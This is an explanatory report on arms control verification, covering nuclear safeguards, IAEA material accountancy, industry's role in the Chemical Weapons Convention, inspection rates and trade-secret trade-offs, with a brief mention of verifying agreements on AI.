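Ballistic missiles became easier to monitor as they grew more distinct from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to better satellites. The two explanations are compatible, since satellites could detect the differences only once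 they existed.

Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures involved could pose an unacceptable risk to both civilian and military uses of space.

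The tally of 23 out of 29 is less impressive than it looks, because the same researchers scored both the technologies and the outcomes. Only five episodes fall in the category where agreement is least likely, and for one of them, motor vehicles, the paper lists no failed talks. However, the researchers were careful to leave out semiconductors and high-performance computers, because governments had shown little interest in limiting them as weapons. Both would have scored as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, so including them would have made the theory look better than it deserved.

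A more serious difficulty is that Vaynman and Volpe give the same scores to chemical technology and modern biotechnology, the two industries that matter most for this subject. They rate both as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to tell apart. Yet they place chemistry among the technologies that states can inspect and biotechnology among those where agreement is least likely. That matches events, since the chemical treaty has inspectors and the talks on a similar protocol for biological weapons collapsed. But the scores cannot explain why the outcomes differed, so something else must have mattered as well.

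### An illustration in numbers

A small model shows how company secrets can close the range between floor and ceiling. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose the intensity of inspection, t, ranges from 0 for none to 1 for complete access, and equals the chance of catching a violation. A state gains 2 by cheating and loses 5 if caught, so cheating brings no expected gain if 5t is at least 2, which requires t to be at least 0.4. The agreement is worth 2 to the inspected state, but inspection exposes military secrets, a loss of 3t. The state will accept inspection as long as 3t is no more than 2, so t can be as high as about 0.67. Any intensity between 0.4 and 0.67 therefore deters cheating and is acceptable to the inspected state.

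Now suppose that the inspected sites belong to companies and that the loss of trade secrets adds 3t to the cost of inspection. The total cost is then 6t, and the ceiling falls to 0.33, which is below the floor.

Managed access rules let a site protect its secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment. If managed access halves the trade-secret cost, the total falls to 4.5t and the ceiling rises to 0.44, which reopens a narrow range. But covering equipment may also hide a violation. If managed access cuts the chance of detection by 15%, the deterrence condition becomes 4.25t ≥ 2, and the range closes again because the floor rises to 0.47, above the ceiling.

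| Case | Floor | Ceiling | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military secrets only | 0.40 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Trade secrets added | 0.40 | 0.33 | No |
| Managed access halves the trade-secret cost | 0.40 | 0.44 | Yes, narrowly |
| Managed access also cuts detection by 15% | 0.47 | 0.44 | No |

With these numbers, managed access defeats its purpose if it reduces detection by more than 10%. In practice, the harm from inspection is unlikely to rise evenly with each visit. The first might expose a company's most valuable process, and later ones might add little. The example also simplifies the ceiling, which in Coe and Vaynman's theory depends on what the other state would do with the information.

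### Compelling or compensating companies

The illustration treats a company's loss as the state's own, but a government could overrule the company, just as governments already make factories admit safety inspectors. If the government gave trade secrets no weight, the ceiling would return to 0.67. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting their armed forces and next about economic strength, which suggests that they would overrule companies when the military stakes were high. They would be less willing if a foreign competitor stood to gain, because the loss would then fall on the national economy.

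After the First World War, the Allies imposed an extreme form of compulsory inspection on Germany, sending inspectors into its factories under the Treaty of Versailles. The inspectors had to separate machinery for general use from machinery meant for weapons, in a country with some 7,000 factories, many of which could make both. Vaynman and Volpe report that the inspectors often could not tell the difference, and that the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. Coe and Vaynman take a more favourable view, citing British and French officials who thought the supervision effective. Even on that view, compulsion only stops a state from limiting inspection, and inspectors still have to recognise violations.

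Compensating a company for lost trade secrets can remove its reason to object to inspections, but it does not reduce the total cost to the country. In the illustration, the trade-secret loss is 1.2 at the minimum inspection level of 0.4. If the government pays the company that amount, the country still bears a total cost of 2.4 for an agreement worth 2. An outside contribution of 0.4, perhaps from other members that want the inspections, would close the gap. The company would also have to show what a leaked process was worth, which is hard to do without describing the process.

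A cheaper way to protect trade secrets is to prepare a site before inspectors arrive. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, examined how the Chemical Weapons Convention would affect industry. It found the trade-off between verification and trade secrets unavoidable but concluded that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. For example, a company can move unrelated documents out of sight without hiding anything that inspectors need.

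### Reducing what inspectors need to see

Negotiators can sometimes limit something more visible than what worries them. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile because a rule covering only nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. They suggest that governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Such broad bans also rule out some harmless uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in principle have banned motor vehicles, which would have been easy to verify but ruinous for the civilian economy.

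A neutral body could also carry out inspections and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out of its teams, and the CIA's infiltration of the Iraq inspections gives states a reason for doubt.

Artificial intelligence is hard to inspect by any of these methods. Vaynman and Volpe predicted in 2023 that controls on military AI would face insurmountable challenges, because military and civilian systems look alike and the technology is spreading into everything. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could change its software as soon as the inspectors left. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes focusing on large data centres, using devices that would check what the chips had computed while keeping models and data confidential. The INF sensor used the same idea, but engineers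 have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices proposed for AI.

### Military value and horror

Governments may not want an arms control agreement even where workable inspections exist. Lamberth and Scharre distinguish between whether arms control is desirable and whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's perceived military value compares with its perceived "horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting a stable balance. Feasibility depends on whether states can check on each other, but also on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it, and how many of them have to join.

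Nuclear weapons cause far greater suffering than chemical weapons, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives a state the same power. Most states have given up chemical weapons, although they have some military use. As CNAS observed, the threat of gas alone forces enemy troops into masks and protective clothing, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Most governments have judged that advantage too small to justify the suffering and the risk of retaliation in kind.

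Some bans have worked without inspectors. The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has held so far, partly because armies gave up little and may still use lasers that temporarily dazzle soldiers. In wartime, fear of retaliation often matters more than a treaty's legal force. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

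This account suffers from hindsight, since weapons tend to look less valuable after states have given them up. But it does show that a general-purpose technology can be controlled. In the decades around 1900, governments made rules for submarines and gas shells without trying to restrict engines or chemistry. Many of these rules failed, but not because of civilian industry. Submarines, for example, had to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed them to fire from even lightly armed vessels.

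Vaynman and Volpe likewise recommend that governments regulate observable behaviour where inspection cannot work. This avoids opening factories and laboratories to inspectors, but other states can respond only after the damage is done. A company could keep improving and selling the technology until a customer misused it.

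## Nuclear safeguards and the influence of plant operators

International inspectors were visiting civilian nuclear plants about three decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened chemical factories to inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Utilities and fuel companies run many of the plants, and their fears about competitors influenced how much inspectors may see. As a result, inspectors work much like financial auditors. They check whether any uranium or plutonium is missing, which seldom requires them to study how a plant makes its product.

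### How inspectors account for nuclear material

In material accountancy, the operator does most of the measuring and the inspectors test its figures:

1. The operator divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones for which it can measure everything that enters and leaves. It records each transfer and, usually once a year, takes stock of what is there.
2. A national office collects the records and reports the amount in each area to the IAEA.
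3. Inspectors compare the report with the plant's books. They do not remeasure everything but, as the lecture notes *International Safeguards* explain, check a statistical sample by counting, weighing or analysing it.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a store or moved a container.

The result comes from a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

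Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. It should have 410 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 407 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

At a power reactor the difference should be zero, because the fuel sits in sealed assemblies that an inspector can count. Plants that handle liquids or powders almost always show some difference, because every measurement has an error and material sticks to pipes and equipment. By 1994 about 70 kg of plutonium had built up in this way at a Japanese fuel plant, and the operator had to clean out equipment to recover most of it. Inspectors have to decide whether a difference is too large to be explained by these causes.

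### What the operators feared

The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the IAEA's earlier safeguards system, which dates from 1965. That system applied to particular plants and shipments, mostly ones that a country had imported on condition that it use them peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, extended safeguards to all nuclear material in a member's peaceful activities.

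West Germany and Japan had advanced nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, so the change affected them most. Both feared that the nuclear powers would use the inspections for commercial espionage while keeping their own plants closed to inspectors, according to *The IAEA Enters a New Era* (1971), a declassified CIA memorandum. In late 1970, Japan complained that IAEA inspectors already seemed to be looking into matters unrelated to the diversion of material.

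The United States tried to remove the grievance by offering to accept inspections too. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants, except those with direct significance for national security, and Britain made a similar offer. The American offer was meant to put American companies under the same burden as their competitors, not to detect a weapons program, which the United States openly had. The CIA judged that the offer "somewhat mollified" the Germans and Japanese.

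The reassurance was slow to take effect. The American agreement came into force only in 1980, and the IAEA has chosen to inspect just a few of the eligible plants because it can use its money better elsewhere. France also made a voluntary offer, which the IAEA says was meant to encourage more countries to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union followed in 1985.

### The bargain of 1970–71

In April 1970 the IAEA's governing board set up a committee, open to all member states, to work out a model safeguards agreement. It met 82 times, usually with 40 to 50 delegations present. Its text became the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153, its document number.

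The text confines routine inspections to "strategic points", where inspectors can most easily measure or observe the material, and gives them no general right to walk through the rest of the plant. Ungerer (1971) represented West Germany in Vienna. His contribution to *Safeguards*, a collection of five negotiators' recollections, listed other protections that mattered to West Germany. The state hands over only the information that safeguards require, the IAEA must keep commercial secrets, and the state can refuse a particular inspector.

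The agreement also caps the time inspectors may spend at each type of plant. A small research reactor might receive one routine visit a year. A commercial plant that separates plutonium from used fuel can receive several person-years of inspection, enough for inspectors to be there continuously.

The United States also got much of what it wanted. Inspectors can come on 24 hours' notice and make some routine visits unannounced. Japan and West Germany had wanted more notice, but the CIA reported that they accepted the shorter period after winning explicit statements that the IAEA would have no role in designing plants and that inspectors would try to minimise disruption. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, writing in the same collection as Ungerer, attached most importance to the agency's right to take its own measurements. He argued that the agency needed objective evidence,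 not the inspected party's word, to conclude that nothing was missing.

The negotiators gave different accounts of who would choose the strategic points. Ungerer wrote that the state and the agency would define them jointly, whereas Kratzer wrote that the agency would select them. Ryukichi Imai, another contributor, admitted that delegates had sometimes understood the same passage differently, and that much would depend on the detailed arrangements for each country.

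### How much was industry's doing

Imai took part in writing the rules while working for the Japan Atomic Power Company, a utility subject to them, and attended many of the committee's meetings. He wanted inspectors to treat the nuclear fuel cycle as a series of blocks, measuring what went into and out of each one without disrupting normal operations or exposing proprietary information. He thought inspectors' visits should be only one of several tools. He was largely satisfied with the result, writing afterwards that the final report contained most of the important principles.

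German industry had influence through parliament. Some officials in Bonn told the Americans that the Bundestag might not ratify the treaty unless German companies were sure that safeguards would not give their French competitors an advantage. Japan would not ratify before West Germany and its neighbours did. Two of the countries whose membership mattered most could therefore delay ratifying until the terms were acceptable to their companies. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

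German researchers also helped to develop the method. In April 1970, the month the committee was set up, Hagen, Nentwich and colleagues published *Development of Safeguards Procedures for a Reprocessing Plant*, a study from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre on how to safeguard a plutonium-separation plant. The IAEA had commissioned the study. Karlsruhe was publicly funded, so its work shows how closely the German state and the nuclear industry cooperated rather than what companies did on their own.

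Matthias Küntzel gave the most critical account in *Bonn und die Bombe* (1992). He argued that no government without nuclear weapons had influenced the treaty's wording more than Bonn. In his view, Bonn hoped to sell nuclear technology, so it worked to keep exports as free as possible and to make military use harder to detect. He thought it also wanted to keep its own nuclear options open, which is a political motive rather than a commercial one. Küntzel interviewed several dozen diplomats and officials, but the West German foreign ministry's files were still closed to him.

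Commercial pressure only partly explains the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had already referred to strategic points in 1968, two years before the committee met. Cost also mattered. The CIA expected the safeguards budget to rise from $1.8 million in 1971 to $5.7 million in 1975, and Kratzer pointed out that the IAEA could not have afforded to keep every plant's accounts itself. Some reliance on operators' records would therefore have been likely even if no company had objected.

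The protections applied everywhere, including in East Germany, which had no private nuclear companies. Its 1972 agreement, published in the country's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), limits routine inspections to strategic points and records and requires the protection of industrial secrets.

The evidence suggests that industry played a fairly large role in limiting inspectors' access and a small role in the rest of the bargain. Companies raised the complaint and proposed part of the remedy, and their governments had reasons to take up the complaint. The operators' governments gave way on notice of inspections and independent measurement, where the United States insisted. Most of the first-hand accounts come from negotiators who were pleased with their work, so these accounts probably understate how hard the delegations fought.

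### The limits of measurement

Nuclear material accountancy works less well in larger plants. According to *Unsafeguardable*, a study from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

A large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year, the amount Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed for. If plutonium makes up 1% of the fuel, 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through each year, and a standard measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kg.

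If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they must ignore any difference smaller than about 1.65 times the standard error of 80 kg, or 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of detection, a real loss must exceed that threshold by another 132 kg. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

The same calculation gives very different answers for a pilot plant and for a shorter accounting period:

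| Plant and period | Plutonium handled | 1% error | Smallest loss reliably detected | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot plant, 25 tonnes of fuel in a year | 250 kg | 2.5 kg | 8 kg | 1 |
| Large plant, one month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | almost 3 |
| Large plant, one year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |

Monthly accounts help detect a sudden theft, but someone could take a little each month. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the smallest detectable loss over a year falls to about 76 kg. If they share a cause, such as a badly calibrated tank, they add up and the figure returns to 264 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg over a year from the accounts alone, the operator would have to measure the plutonium to within about 0.03%.

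To carry off 264 kg unnoticed, a thief would also have to defeat the cameras, seals and radiation detectors that cover the exits. Inspectors can use this equipment to check for signs that someone has removed material, but not to confirm how much is there.

The problem has long been public. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set it out for plutonium plants in 1990. Better instruments have reduced measurement errors, but a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium still needs far more precise measurements than a pilot plant to give the same assurance.

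### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq's nuclear material accounts balanced while its government was trying to build a bomb. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a full safeguards agreement. Inspectors regularly checked the declared material at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, partly housed in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on what states declared.

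The limits on inspection that operators had won only partly explain why inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear work. The limits kept routine inspectors out of the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha, but free access to the whole site would not have led them to the undeclared enrichment plant that Iraq was building at Tarmiya. INFCIRC/153 also allows "special inspections" beyond the strategic points if the agency lacks the information it needs, but before 1991 the agency had not used that power to search for secret sites. Küntzel cited Iraq as proof that the policy of light controls and free exports had failed. His argument is stronger on exports than on controls, since German firms and engineers had helped Iraq with centrifuges.

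In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. It requires the state to declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Under the protocol, a state must declare a workshop that makes centrifuge rotors even if the workshop has never held uranium. The older agreements did not require this when the Khan network was placing its orders.

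The protocol also lets inspectors visit places away from the strategic points, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. Companies kept some protection, because a state can arrange managed access to shield commercially sensitive information. German negotiators had much less influence than in 1970, and the agency's staff and the United States largely led the negotiations.

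The wider declarations have revealed some secret nuclear work. In 2004, a few months after its protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that government scientists had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

A state can refuse the Additional Protocol and remain a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in good standing. About 140 states had a protocol in force at the end of 2024, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt did not. Iran signed one in 2003 but did not ratify it, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the terms.

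### The reactor exporters' code

At the launch of a voluntary code for reactor exporters in 2011, Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, pointed out that existing agreements on nuclear exports did not explicitly apply to private companies. Carnegie had been trying to fill that gap since October 2008, when it brought the main reactor vendors together.

Eleven companies helped draft the text over three years and seven rounds of talks. A competition lawyer attended every meeting, because rivals who agree on terms of sale can break antitrust law. The text was ready by autumn 2010, but the Fukushima accident delayed its release until September 2011, according to *About NuPoC* (2020), the project's own history.

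The first list of adopters had ten names, including Areva, Westinghouse, Toshiba, the Korea Electric Power Company and Russia's Atomstroyexport. Several belonged wholly or mainly to governments. The China National Nuclear Corporation helped write the code but did not adopt it. At the time, the company was building reactors in Pakistan, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2016 the list had grown to twelve, mostly through subsidiaries and sister companies of earlier adopters.

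The *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015) is a code of six principles, on safety, security, the environment, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and ethics. It is not legally binding, and it sets vendors a lower standard on non-proliferation than on safety. Before signing a contract, a vendor should judge for itself whether the customer's country has adequate safety institutions and accident compensation. On non-proliferation, the vendor promises mainly to obey its own government's export laws.

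Under the code, vendors agree to consider safeguards when they design a plant and to report serious concerns to their home government. If a customer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty or tests a bomb, they agree to consult that government and follow its instructions. The code only "welcomes" export agreements that require the customer to have an Additional Protocol, so a vendor can sell to a country without one.

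Each company decides how to apply the code internally. The vendors met periodically to compare experience and revised the text six times between December 2011 and October 2014, but no outsider checked what the companies did. *Nuclear Energy* (Decker and Rauhut 2016), a Stimson Center study based on more than 150 confidential interviews, concluded that the incentives to comply were limited without transparent third-party checks.

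The Carnegie Endowment suspended the project in 2016, according to its *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*. Toshiba, Hitachi-GE and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries still affirmed the principles in a 2020 notice from JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association.

The code may have made some vendors more careful about where they sold reactors, particularly when it came to safety. But the accounts that Carnegie and the vendors published don't mention any sale that a company refused or changed because of the code, or any company that faced consequences for ignoring it.

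## Inspecting the chemical industry

Chemical plants far outnumber nuclear plants, which are few and large and whose locations governments know. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants in the early 1990s, accounting for roughly a third of the world's capacity, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Nearly all the ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is both a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink and a starting material for mustard gas.

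The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention needed inspection rules that chemical companies would tolerate, and companies helped write them. No other weapons treaty has involved private firms so fully. Companies have accepted inspections for more than 25 years, but at the current rate inspectors visit an ordinary plant only about once every 34 years.

### How companies joined the talks

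American chemical firms at first opposed arms control. Some had made poison gas in the First World War, and they lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment traces their change of attitude to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could damage their reputations. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of the country's production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons.

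*Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes how the Pugwash movement took diplomats to chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States in the late 1970s and organised more visits in the 1980s. On these visits, negotiators and industry experts could discuss problems that were not yet ready for the formal talks in Geneva. From 1988, governments also tried out draft inspection procedures at working plants, and companies ran their own tests.

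In October 1987 the CMA's board committed the association to work for the treaty. Senior executives from ten large companies formed a group that met regularly with American officials. In September 1989 the Australian government hosted a conference in Canberra that brought together some 400 delegates from more than 60 countries and representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and Western Europe jointly promised to help governments achieve a ban. An industry forum that grew out of the conference then met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators.

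The forum's members helped to write the procedures for inspecting commercial plants, the limits on what inspectors may see and the rules on confidential information. Will Carpenter, who chaired the Chemical Manufacturers Association's group, said that industry had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality". He had an interest in claiming this influence, but the Office of Technology Assessment also credited the forum with several of the treaty's protections for business.

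Industry asked for less inspection in some respects, but it also proposed extending inspections to more plants. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made known dual-use chemicals, most of which were in Western countries. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making a chemical weapon or its ingredients, whatever it made at the time. In return they wanted procedures that would protect their business interests. The negotiators widened the system considerably, but not as far as industry had proposed. The US government had liked the idea at first, then realised that it would open some sensitive military sites to routine visits. Some developing countries thought it would hurt their young chemical industries.

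### What the companies wanted

By the 1980s the big American chemical companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not have cost them sales, and opposing one would have looked bad. They also expected governments to agree on some kind of treaty eventually and preferred to influence it early.

The 1991 proposal also had a commercial purpose. If inspectors visited only Western makers of dual-use chemicals, those companies would bear costs and risks that their competitors elsewhere avoided. Spreading the visits across all capable plants would make the burden more equal and a visit to any one plant less likely. It would also serve the treaty's purpose by making it harder for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory.

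Trade gave companies another reason to want their governments to join. The treaty restricts sales of certain chemicals to countries that have not joined. Governments meant this to pressure hostile states, but it would also apply to the United States if the Senate refused to ratify. The CMA estimated that this would put $600 million a year in American sales at risk. The Clinton White House used that figure in a fact sheet, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

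### The business case against the treaty

Other American companies disliked the treaty, or had never heard of it. On 15 April 1997, two weeks before it was due to take effect, Senator Jesse Helms held a hearing on how it would affect business. In his opening statement, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), he disputed that the CMA spoke for everyone. He said the association had 191 member companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. He warned that inspectors from Iran or China might demand to see a small firm's records and leave with its secrets.

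Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that about 2,000 companies would have obligations, and that nine-tenths of them would only have to file a short form. He said eleven American facilities would fall under the strictest rules, fewer than 35 under the next set and about 100 under the third. Breweries and makers of explosives, plastics and fuels were exempt. The White House expected routine inspections and detailed reporting to fall mainly on about 140 companies, many of them CMA members. It also pointed out that a trade association of some 260 mostly small chemical makers supported ratification.

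Biden used his numbers to answer the claim that inspectors would visit thousands of small firms, but the numbers did not refute an argument that Helms borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. Rumsfeld had argued that large companies cope so well with regulation that it protects them from smaller rivals. The Office of Technology Assessment had likewise found that the treaty's paperwork would be a proportionately greater burden for small companies. An industry association can help write rules in good faith and still underestimate a burden that its largest members hardly notice.

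The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition required a criminal search warrant before inspectors could carry out a challenge inspection at an American company that refused them entry.

### A ban by purpose and checks by list

Under the treaty, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, covers even substances that nobody had thought of when diplomats wrote the text.

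In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists began making it in laboratories in the 1990s as a possible painkiller but gave up because the dose was too hard to control. The OPCW does not list epibatidine, but its Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon under the convention, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. He repeated this in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

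Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the checks depend on lists of chemicals and their quantities. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how useful they are for weapons and how little they are used for anything else. A fourth group covers unscheduled organic chemicals, because a plant that makes them may be able to switch to more dangerous ones.

| Group | Examples | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above | Minimum notice | Length of visit |
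|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 g | All declared sites | 24 hours | Set by agreement |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many dyes, solvents and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

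The thresholds exempt small users from the system, which is tolerable because an army needs chemical weapons by the tonne. Terrorists can attack with far less, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it used only a few litres of impure sarin on the Tokyo subway. Biological agents can be grown from a tiny sample, which is one reason negotiators could not simply copy the model for biology.

### A visit to a 250-tonne plant

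Suppose a company makes 250 tonnes a year of a dye ingredient that is on no schedule and contains no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The company must declare the plant and admit inspectors. If the plant made only 150 tonnes, it would have no duties under the treaty.

Each year the company reports to its country's National Authority, which has until the end of March to send the declaration to the OPCW. The company states where the site is, broadly what it does and which range its output falls in, but does not have to name the chemical. Its output is in the lowest range, under 1,000 tonnes.

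The OPCW then chooses sites of this kind largely at random, with weights that spread visits between countries. Sites that have already been inspected should be chosen less often. The number of visits a country must accept each year at Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites combined is capped at 20 or at three plus 5% of its declared sites, whichever is lower. A country with 20 such sites can therefore receive up to four visits, one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive at most 20, one for every 50. This formula equalises the burden between countries more than between plants, although industry had wanted an equal burden.

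If the dye plant is selected for inspection, the company has at least five days to prepare. The inspectors arrive with officials from the National Authority, listen to a presentation and a safety briefing, and then have 24 hours on site. They check that the declaration is accurate and that the site is not making scheduled chemicals, particularly those on Schedule 1. They walk through the plant, ask about its reactors, storage and waste treatment, and compare what they see with the records.

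Managed access applies throughout the inspection, so the company might switch off a screen or show only the part of a document that answers the inspectors' question. If it refuses a request, it should offer another way to settle the point. Inspectors have no access to other plants on the same site unless the country agrees to it to clear up an ambiguity.

Changes in the industry have made some inspections harder. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for a 2008 treaty review by the industry's world body, the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), explains that computers now run most large plants from a central control room. These computers can show exactly which reactions have taken place, which makes them the best evidence an inspector could have, but they also show much of what a competitor would want to know. Many plants are also in industrial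 parks, whose managers may have no authority to let inspectors into a tenant's building.

The old signs of weapons work have become less useful. Double-walled pipes, remote controls and protective clothing might once have suggested that a plant handled something very poisonous, but according to ICCA they are now common even where the materials are fairly harmless. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, safer factories have made military production harder to distinguish from civilian production.

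Inspectors can ask for a sample if they doubt what they are told. The plant's staff normally take it while the inspectors watch. The team can set its analytical instrument to report only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty, so it can learn whether sarin is present without learning the recipe for a dye the plant makes. Afterwards both sides go through the preliminary findings, which the team must hand over in writing within 24 hours. The inspectors then have ten days to draft the final report, and the inspected country can add comments before the report goes to the Director-General. The OPCW's confidentiality rules are supposed to protect the company's secrets.

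### How often inspectors come

The OPCW's annual report for 2024 counted 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection in 80 countries (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors made 241 industry visits a year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut that to about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021. Inspectors made 200 visits in both 2024 and 2025, and the OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

The average interval between visits depends heavily on what a site makes:

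| Type of site | Open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspected in 2025 | Average interval at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years |

The dye plant therefore has about a 3% chance of an inspection in any year, and about a 26% chance of at least one in ten years if each year's draw is independent. Even if all the extra inspections planned for 2027 went to plants like it, the average interval between inspections would fall only to 26 years.

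Few visits involve a chemical test. Inspectors took samples on six of their 200 industry visits in 2024, and on two visits in the previous four years combined. Before the pandemic, they usually took samples on around ten visits a year. If sampling were spread evenly over all visits, the dye plant's chance of a visit with sampling would be less than one in a thousand each year.

A funding shortage may reduce the number of visits further. In March 2026 the OPCW warned that higher travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing the year's plan. By October the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution for the year, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). In November the OPCW reported that about a quarter of its budget was missing. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations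 starting December 1* (2026) reported that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had asked every division to pause operational activities from that date. In 2025 inspectors made 46 of their 200 industry visits between the October council session and the end of December, so a pause in December could leave the 2026 plan well short.

### What the visits have found

The OPCW recorded no uncertainties about compliance in its 2024 inspections. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections the inspectors recommended that the country add information to its declarations. Because of errors in declarations, inspectors also went to three plants that were not subject to inspection.

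Inspectors mostly correct bad paperwork, which is common. Only 76 of the 102 countries that reported on their past activities in 2024 met the deadline. Exporting and importing countries are supposed to declare the same shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, but their declarations did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare. That is a poor rate for a system meant to reveal diversions. Many mismatches probably come from different rules and careless reporting. ICCA complained that countries' thresholds for declaring a chemical in a mixture ranged from 0 to 80%, so the same shipment could be declarable in one country and not in the other.

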